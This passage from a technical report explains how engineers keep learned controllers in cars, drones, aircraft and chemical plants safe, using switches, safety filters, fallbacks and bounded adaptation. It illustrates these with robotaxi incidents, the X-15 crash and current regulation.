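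In the braking example, the baseline controller could brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the switch checks every 0.1 s and the brakes take their normal 0.2 s to respond. In the worst case, the learned model accelerates the car at 2 m/s² throughout these 0.3 s. The car then travels 6.1 m, reaches 20.6 m/s and needs another 35.4 m to stop. The switch therefore has to act when the obstacle is 41.5 m away. A healthy model gives its brake command at 45 m, so the switch rarely changes what the car does.

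The switch works without any diagnosis of whether or why the model is wrong, which is a great advantage because monitors of learned models still raise many false alarms. Another advantage is that engineers have to verify only the switch, the baseline controller and the state estimate, however large the learned policy is.

F-16 fighters have carried this kind of system since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the advanced controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it up. It acts only at the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying.

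The baseline controller is harder to design for a machine that cannot simply stop. Zhou, Wang and colleagues flew a drone that responds to a complete rotor failure by switching to a controller that stops controlling its heading. Detecting a lost propeller took 0.184 s, but the drone then needed almost 3 s to steady itself. The recoverable set therefore has to allow for the drone's movement during those 3 s.

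### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the model's command instead of replacing the controller. Engineers first define a function h of the state that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then requires:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how fast the plant may approach the edge. Far from it, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h never shrinks faster than e^(−αt), so a plant that starts out safe stays safe. In each control period, the filter looks for the command u closest to the model's command:

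minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

For the braking car, h can be the remaining safety margin that a monitor would calculate, here without the latency term:

h = d − v²/12

If the car brakes with a deceleration b, h changes at a rate of −v·(1 − b/6). Substituting this into the condition gives the weakest braking that the filter accepts:

b ≥ 6·(1 − α·h/v)

The table shows the result at 20 m/s with α = 1 per second, ignoring latency.

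| Distance to obstacle | h | Weakest braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | None |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | None |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 41 m | 7.7 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

If the model commands braking of 1 m/s² at 45 m, the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s², but it would leave a command of 6 m/s² unchanged. With α = 2 per second, the filter would not intervene until the obstacle was 43.3 m away, and it would then have to increase the braking more quickly.

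A filter disturbs the model less than a switch does, but it needs equations that predict how each command changes h. For a robot arm, engineers can write these equations for the distance to a person or the speed of the gripper. They can't easily write them for whether the robot is holding the right medicine bottle, so a filter can keep a vision-language-action model from hitting someone but not from handing over the wrong bottle.

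### What both methods take for granted

The proofs behind a Simplex switch or a safety filter apply to the plant the engineers described. After the failures covered so far, the real plant no longer matches that description. In the next table, the car again travels at 20 m/s, and the baseline controller takes over when the estimated distance reaches 41.5 m.

| Assumption | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
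| The state estimate is right | The distance estimate is 25% too high | The car hits the obstacle at 7.0 m/s |
| The actuators deliver the command | The brakes deliver 70% | The car hits the obstacle at 9.2 m/s |
| The command takes effect in time | The brakes respond after 0.6 s instead of 0.2 s | The car hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s |

Without any of these failures, it would stop with 4.2 m to spare.

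Engineers can build the failures into the calculation. To allow for brakes at 70%, the switch would have to act at 56.6 m. But the model doesn't brake until 45 m, so the switch would take over before every stop, even when the model is working well.

Delay affects a safety filter in the same way as any other controller. Suppose a carriage is standing 50 cm from a wall, and its policy keeps commanding a speed of 1 m/s towards it. With h as the distance to the wall and α = 2 per second, the filter limits the speed to twice the distance per second. The carriage slows as it approaches and never touches the wall. But if the filter receives each distance 0.3 s late, the carriage hits the wall at 45 cm/s. The filter's equation is the same as that of the carriage loop with k replaced by α, so it prevents a collision only if ατ is at most 1/e, which here means a delay of no more than 0.18 s. A longer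 delay requires a smaller α, or a filter that subtracts the distance the carriage has covered during the delay.

The safeguard, like a monitor, should share as little as possible with the model it guards. For example, the switch could use a separate radar, or the car could keep a conventional emergency braking system like Volvo's.

### Which response fits which alarm

Both methods need a safe action to fall back on. Engineers can choose from several, and each requires something different to be working.

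| Fallback | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Working brakes, and a place where a stationary machine does no harm |
| Degraded operation, such as driving more slowly | An alarm before the emergency, and a hazard that lower speed reduces |
| Human takeover | A person who is attentive and has enough time |
| Remote help | A machine that can wait, a connection and a free operator |
| Narrower operating conditions | Early knowledge of where and when the hazard will occur |

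Operating safely with a fault can require only a small reduction in speed. If the car learns during ordinary driving that its brakes deliver only 70% of their normal braking, it can slow from 20 to 16.9 m/s. It can then start braking at 45 m as before and still stop with the original margin of 7.7 m. If it learns of the fault only at 45 m, it is too late to stop in time.

### Handing control to a person

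UN Regulation No. 157 specifies how cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads hand control back to the driver. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 s after the prompt. It slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The system must also respond by itself to an imminent collision.

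At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 m in those 10 s and another 50 m while it brakes at 4 m/s². The handover therefore suits the end of a motorway or approaching rain, which the car can anticipate, but not an obstacle at 45 m. It also works only if the system can still drive for 10 s after it detects its limits. In some crashes, Tesla's visibility alerts came immediately before the impact or not at all, so the driver had far less than 10 s. Tesla's system requires constant supervision and belongs to a different category, but a driver's reaction time doesn't depend on the category. The UN regulation doesn't apply in the United States, so it didn't cover the American cases below.

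In a chemical plant, people may have much longer to respond. If a reactor warms by one degree a minute and becomes dangerous 15 degrees above the alarm threshold, the operators have a quarter of an hour. Nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance for such plants on 3 December 2025. It covers operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in factories, power grids and waterworks. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that heads the list, they recommend that operators:

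- be able to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant leaves the AI system;
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of both safety and latency;
- add the new ways in which an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing it, to their existing safety procedures.

The agencies distinguish systems that only make recommendations from those that act on the plant directly, where a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. For the latter, they advise plants to use a threshold, a second sensor or a change of state as a trigger for bringing a person into the decision. They let each plant set its own thresholds, which is sensible because a temperature that is safe for one reactor may not be safe for another.

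Returning to manual control also requires operators who can still run the equipment without AI. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose this skill, and that false alarms add to their mental load and can lead to further errors. Manual control is probably a weak fallback if operators take over only once a year, in an emergency, and do not practise in between.

While the AI system runs the plant, the commands of the conventional controller waiting to take over have no effect, so that controller can develop the same integrator windup as the cruise control with a weak engine. Its first command after taking over may then be far too strong. Engineers avoid this by continually adjusting the controller's accumulated error so that its command matches the one the plant is receiving.

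### When pulling over is the wrong response

The Cruise robotaxi mentioned at the start of the report shows how a fallback can itself be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over, as it was designed to do after one. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 m.

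No sensor or actuator had broken, so this was a design gap. Pulling over was safe only if the software had classified the collision correctly. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

Staying still can also create a hazard, such as when a car stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. The designer therefore needs to ask which response does the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong. After an impact that the software can't explain, staying still gives a person time to look under the car, while pulling over immediately does more harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

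### Remote help in a power cut

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, but they can stop and request help from a remote worker. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

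Waymo described the day in a filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo (2026)). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulties. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

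Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 20 remote workers need 30 s per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get an answer soon. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait two and a half minutes. Requests have risen by less than half, but the wait keeps growing until demand falls to 40 a minute.

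Remote help works well when cars get into difficulty independently, but the power cut put hundreds of them in the same difficulty at once. Waymo had already begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm because the power cut also affected its own buildings.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals. Waymo knew of only two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars.

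City officials were more critical at a hearing in March 2026, where they showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. The hotline was the backup for when the first fallback failed, and the same surge had overloaded it. Both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to remove its disabled cars, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

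Some of the stopped cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. His description fits Waymo's account. Each car did what its designers intended, but the fleet had outgrown the procedure. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmations early on as a precaution and was adapting them to its current scale.

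The company has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which helps it suspend its service sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This removes some of the human checks, so it is safe only if the cars judge dark junctions well without them. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is encouraging, but the company doesn't report how many of these crossings involved a confirmation. The robotics survey *Physical AI* notes more generally that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

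### Floods and the limits of a weather rule

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (18 m/s). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads and lose control in the water (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

This was also a gap in design, since the car had detected the hazard. In effect, it went into degraded operation when it should have stopped. Driving slowly helps when grip is poor or the view ahead is short, but deep water is still dangerous at low speed.

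Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could operate. As an interim measure while it worked on the software, it changed the cars' maps and added weather restrictions to keep them off fast roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. Such changes can protect a whole fleet within hours, long before engineers have corrected and tested a model.

A month later, on 20 May, the restrictions failed in Atlanta. A sudden downpour flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. One empty car got stuck and needed recovery. Waymo said the storm had held up only "a handful" of others.

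A passenger described one of these rides in AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Her car got stuck three times. It first tried to pull over into a flooded car park, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and got out by itself after several minutes. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through, and a remote worker had to reverse it again. The 20-minute journey took two and a half hours.

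The weather rule had its own detection delay. Forecasters had to recognise the danger, Waymo had to act on it, and the cars had to leave the area before the water rose. If this took too long, the cars still had the original weakness. No weather rule would detect a flood without rain, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about such floods.

Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after the storm. In November 2026, it did the same in San Francisco after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Suspending service is the most reliable way to narrow the operating conditions, but it doesn't help cars already in floodwater.

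### Freeway work zones and California's ban

A restriction to certain roads is easier to enforce than a weather rule, because a freeway is always in the same place and the car only has to follow its map. Waymo used this kind of limit repeatedly in 2026. The company describes the first events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

- **11 and 19 April.** In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned freeway work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.
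- **18 May.** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- **8 June.** Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.
- **16 to 29 June.** All cars capable of driverless operation received new software. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo gives two causes for the May events. Some cars may not have recognised the work zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo mentions no broken sensor, so this was again a gap in design, partly in perception and partly in planning. With the new software, a car slows when it detects that it may be in a work zone, and Waymo has made more remote help available in work zones.

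After the correction, three Waymo cars still entered an active work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the encounters in work zones had caused no collisions or injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November 2026 by banning Waymo from operating or testing its driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department announced the ban on 17 November. It called the vehicles "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. The ban remains in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, and the department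 will then review whether the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo may still drive on ordinary streets.

Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other US markets. It plans to continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that these tests will take place outside California.

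*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on a fix, so restricting the cars to other roads was the only protection for the time being. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

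## When should the model be retrained, and may it adapt while running?

A fallback or a restriction keeps a faulty model from causing harm but does not correct the model. If the plant has changed permanently, engineers have to change the model too. They can retrain it on a schedule or after an alarm, or let it adapt while it runs.

| Strategy | Speed of response | True values needed | Main risk |
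|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Up to one full interval late | A new set for every round | Nobody notices a change between two rounds |
| Retraining after an alarm | Detection delay, plus the time to collect data, train and test | Enough to detect the change and then to retrain | Engineers mistake the cause, or retrain on too little data |
| Continuous adaptation | Often seconds to hours | A steady stream | The model learns noise and faults, and nobody tests each new version |

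A schedule suits slow, predictable drift but would not help with a sudden change such as a rain shower. The gas sensor whose signal rises by 0.02 a month can drift by 0.15 before the model confuses the two gases, so recalibrating every three months would limit the drift to 0.06.

Retraining after an alarm can still be slow. In the chemical plant with one laboratory result every eight hours, detecting a moderate shift and then collecting 50 new results for retraining would take almost three weeks. In the meantime, the operators need some other way to correct the estimate.

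Continuous adaptation works best when true values arrive quickly, as the half-hourly demand data did in the French lockdown.

### How retraining can teach a fault

In the reactor whose thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, a monitor that predicts the temperature from the heater's power can detect the fault. Suppose the engineers mistake its alarm for drift and retrain the model on last month's log. The new model predicts 80 degrees, so the residual disappears and the alarm stops, but the reactor is still at 85 degrees. If a technician then fits an accurate thermometer, it reads 85 and the monitor raises a false alarm.

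Retraining can also destroy redundancy. Engineers can use lidar distances as the true values when retraining a camera model. If the lidar reads 25% too high, the retrained camera model will too. The difference between their readings would have raised an alarm before retraining, but now both give the same wrong distance, so the car could hit an obstacle without any alarm.

A model that adapts continuously makes the same mistake, with no engineer in between who might question the data.

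### Why a well-controlled plant gives poor training data

Even correct measurements may not show what has changed. Suppose engineers want to estimate a brake's effectiveness λ and offset b from n commands u and the decelerations they produced. Whether the data can separate the two depends on this quantity:

D = n·Σu² − (Σu)²

If all the commands are equal, D is zero and infinitely many combinations of λ and b fit equally well. Commands of 2 and 4 m/s² give D = 4, while commands of 2.0 and 2.1 m/s² give D = 0.01. If each measured deceleration is typically wrong by 0.1 m/s², the typical error in λ is 0.07 for the first pair of commands and 1.4 for the second. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, an error of 1.4 makes the estimate useless.

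A good controller keeps the plant close to one operating point, so its commands barely vary. Recording for longer reduces the error only slowly, because halving it takes four times as much data.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the general condition, called persistent excitation, which requires the signals to vary enough in every time window of a given length to distinguish all the unknown parameters. They also point out that a controller can follow its target accurately without this condition, and therefore without learning the true parameters. Accurate tracking is thus weak evidence that the model has learned the plant.

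Engineers can add variation with a test input, like the one that distinguishes a faulty thermometer from a weak heater, but every test disturbs production. The control theorist Feldbaum called this problem dual control in 1960. A command should both probe the plant and control it cautiously, but more probing usually means less caution.

### A simple update rule

Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation, is much older than today's neural networks. Its best-known early rule, the MIT rule of 1958, was meant for aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with speed and altitude. In discrete steps, it reads:

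new parameter = old parameter − γ · error · (change in error per unit of parameter)

The constant γ sets the size of the steps. Take a car that estimates the effectiveness of its brakes. It predicts a deceleration of λ̂·u, where λ̂ is its current estimate, and measures a. The error is λ̂·u − a, which changes by u for each unit of λ̂, so the rule becomes:

new λ̂ = λ̂ − γ · (λ̂·u − a) · u

Suppose the true value is 0.7, the estimate starts at 1, and the car brakes gently at u = 2 with γ = 0.1. The car predicts 2 m/s² and measures 1.4, so the estimate falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, to 0.88. Each further update removes 40% of the remaining error, and after five updates in total the estimate is 0.72. When the car isn't braking, u is zero and the estimate doesn't change.

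The same rule fails in an emergency stop. At u = 6, the first update moves the estimate from 1 to −0.08, and the next moves it to 2.73. Dividing each step by 1 + u² prevents this. For such a rule, Annaswamy and Fradkov require γ to lie between 0 and 2. Without noise, the estimate then never moves further from the true value.

### How noise can make an adaptive loop unstable

Adjusting the controller's gain directly is riskier than adjusting an estimate. The tilting machine from the section on actuators falls over if its gain k is 5 per second and its actuators deliver half of their normal force, because it then needs a k above 6. A simple rule raises the gain for as long as there is an error:

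dk/dt = γ·m²

Here m is the measured error. With no noise, k stops rising once the machine is steady.

The carriage on a rail could use this rule with γ = 0.1, errors in centimetres and a starting k of 5 per second. If the carriage starts 10 cm from its target and there is no latency or sensor noise, k rises to 5.9 and stays there. But a real position sensor has noise, and m² is positive whether the noise is positive or negative. With typical noise of 1 mm, k therefore rises by at least 0.001 every second on average, even when the carriage is on target.

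With a latency of 0.1 s, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds (π/2)/0.1 = 15.7. Noise alone raises k to that value in about three hours. For most of that time, the carriage stays within millimetres of its target, so nothing looks wrong. Once the swings begin to grow, the larger errors raise k faster.

The rule's designer might have left the latency out of the equations. Engineers call such omitted effects unmodelled dynamics, and other examples are a motor's lag and the bending of a wing. In equations without latency, the carriage is stable at any positive k, so the rule would appear safe.

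Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) raised this objection against the adaptive controllers of their time in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The stability proofs for those controllers assumed that the equations of the plant had the right form. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a disturbance, or a sine wave at certain frequencies in the target signal, could raise the gain until the dynamics those equations left out made the loop unstable. The journal printed the paper with a commentary because it had already caused years of debate.

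Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this drift to integrator windup because the update rule, like an integrator, adds up errors over time. They also describe a related effect called bursting. While the plant is quiet, the data contain little information about the parameters, which can drift until the loop begins to oscillate. The oscillation adds enough variation to the data for the parameters to recover, and the plant becomes quiet again. An operator would see long periods of good control interrupted by short periods of large errors.

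### Dead zones, bounds and pauses

Engineers have several ways to limit the drift, and each gives up some of the ability to adapt.

| Protection | Effect on the carriage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone: no update while the measured error is below 5 mm | Noise of 1 mm almost never changes k | The controller doesn't learn from small errors |
| Bound: k may not exceed 12 | The loop stays stable at a latency of 0.1 s | It no longer protects if the latency exceeds 0.13 s |
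| Leakage: k returns towards 5 by 1% of the difference each second | Noise raises k only to about 5.1 | The controller also forgets a real fault |
| Pause: no update after a sensor alarm or at an actuator's limit | Readings that the monitor recognises as false cannot change k | It depends on the monitor |

*Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) compared an ordinary drone autopilot in simulation with four adaptive ones, three with different dead zones and one with none. All four adaptive autopilots followed the planned path about equally well, and better than the ordinary one. Without a dead zone, however, the gains drifted and the drone's pitch oscillated rapidly, which a test of path-following alone would not have shown.

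Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that bounding the parameters keeps all signals finite for a class of simple plants that includes the example of Rohrs and colleagues. This does not guarantee safety, because finite signals can still be too large for a real machine.

Choosing the bound is harder than applying it. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that a bound prevented drift in experiments on pressure control for rocket engines, but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting it. One suggestion, reasonable on a test stand but not in a car with passengers, is to run the system several times without a bound and observe how far the parameters move.

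### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. On 15 November 1967, one of the three aircraft broke apart and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. That aircraft was the only one of the three with an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident in which crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive controller.

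The MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could. It filtered its output to detect oscillations at the frequencies where instability was likely. It lowered the gains when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised them otherwise. Pilots generally rated the aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially on re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

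- **10:31:07.** One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes.
- **10:31:28.** Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments.
- **10:31:40 to 10:32:00.** He rocks the wings for an experiment and exceeds the planned angles. The nose begins to drift to the right.
- **10:34:01.** He reports a spin.
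- **10:34:30.** The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive.
- **10:34:37.** The MH-96 begins to oscillate and drives the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° a second.
- **10:34:54.** The aircraft begins to break up.

Loads from the adaptive controller's oscillation thus destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. But the oscillation began more than half a minute after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin.

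Barshi and colleagues attribute the earlier steps to other causes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment that arced. Adams's responses suggest that he mistook one display mode of an important instrument for the other. Ground controllers kept telling him that the flight looked good despite clear signs of malfunction. If they had aborted the mission, the aircraft could very likely have recovered. Under an extremely heavy workload, Adams apparently also forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

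In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a simulation to examine the controller's part. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, starting 80 s into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading by about 15°, left its planned path near the highest point, entered a spin and showed the oscillation. Its wings didn't rock excessively, and unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered from the spin.

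The 80% loss is an assumption. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript, without recorded flight data, so they show only that such a fault could produce most of these events. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), examines with suitable caution how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

Dydek and colleagues also replaced the MH-96 in the simulation with a modern adaptive controller that bounds its parameters, allows for actuator limits, uses more measurements and builds on a conventional controller. With the same fault, it completed the flight. They greatly overstate this result when they conclude that modern controllers would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. They tested only one fault, of a kind the new controller was designed for, and no controller would have corrected the displays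 or the decisions on the ground.

### Adapting a neural network

Most proofs in adaptive control cover a few parameters whose effects are added together, but a neural network has millions or billions of weights that interact. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers have therefore often adjusted only the last layer and left the others fixed. When the inner layers change too, very few results guarantee that learning converges. A vision-language-action model that updated all its weights while controlling a robot would have no such guarantee.

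Some recent methods described earlier avoid the problem by adapting something smaller than the network. The robot policy with a health estimate for each joint updates only that estimate. The drone controller of Kim and colleagues and the soft sensor of Zong and colleagues each add a correction of limited size.

When engineers limit a correction or bound a parameter, they know how large an effect the adaptation can have if it goes wrong, and they can include that error in the safety margin. The tests of these methods were too short or too artificial to show whether the estimates and corrections would drift over months of use.

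### Changing a model step by step

Retraining offline gives engineers time to check the new model before it controls anything. A careful change could proceed as follows:

1. **Diagnose the cause.** If a sensor or actuator is faulty, repair it and exclude the affected data from training. Retrain only if the plant or its surroundings have changed.
2. **Test on old and new conditions separately.** A stopping-distance model retrained only on a dry summer would predict too short a distance on the next wet road.
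3. **Run the new model without control authority.** It receives live measurements, but the old model still commands the actuators. Engineers compare the two and measure the new model's latency.
4. **Release it in stages.** Begin with a few machines or with easy conditions, and set in advance the results that would stop the release.
5. **Keep a way back.** Store the old model together with its calibration and the thresholds of its monitors.

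Running a new model without letting it control the system can't show how its actions would change its inputs. If the new model would steer slightly to the left, the old model still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the next image comes from there. Engineers therefore also need tests in simulation or on a track in which the new model controls the car. Running both models on the same processor can also slow the old one down, which would make the test itself a hazard.

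A staged release catches common failures much sooner than rare ones. If a failure occurs once every N kilometres on average, a fleet has to drive about 3N kilometres to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A hundred cars that each drive 200 km a day would cover that distance in a day and a half for a failure that occurs once every 10,000 km, but would take 150 days for one that occurs once every million km.

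Tesla's faulty update of October 2021 shows the value of being able to undo an update, because the company could restore older software on affected cars within about a day. But restoring an old model is safe only if the plant still resembles the data that model was trained on. After a permanent change, such as a heavier payload, engineers need a more cautious fallback. Retraining also changes the model's internal features, so engineers have to recalibrate any monitor that uses them.

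### Rules on changes and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get changes to a learned model authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and how they affect the device's benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. For an insulin pump, the plan might cover retraining the glucose model on data from more patients, with fixed limits on the model's error.

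ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence to the existing safety standards for road vehicles, including measures during operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard.

Under the EU's 2023 machinery regulation, the maker of a safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning has to involve an independent body in certifying it. The regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules during learning if they could create a hazard, which in control terms means the maker has to bound the adaptation and justify the bound.

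The guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. It lists model drift as a risk of its own, caused by data that the original training set didn't represent or by alterations to the production process. The agencies recommend that plants:

- test a model first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, with real hardware in the loop;
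- move it into production for further tests only after that;
- log the inputs and outputs of every AI component;
- record a known good state, so that operators can tell when to restore a backup.

The agencies also advise plants to keep updating their models with new operating data to make them more precise. Updating a model with readings from a faulty thermometer could build the thermometer's error into the model, so plants should first check the sensors that supplied the data. The agencies acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI mostly address office and business systems, not computers that control physical processes.
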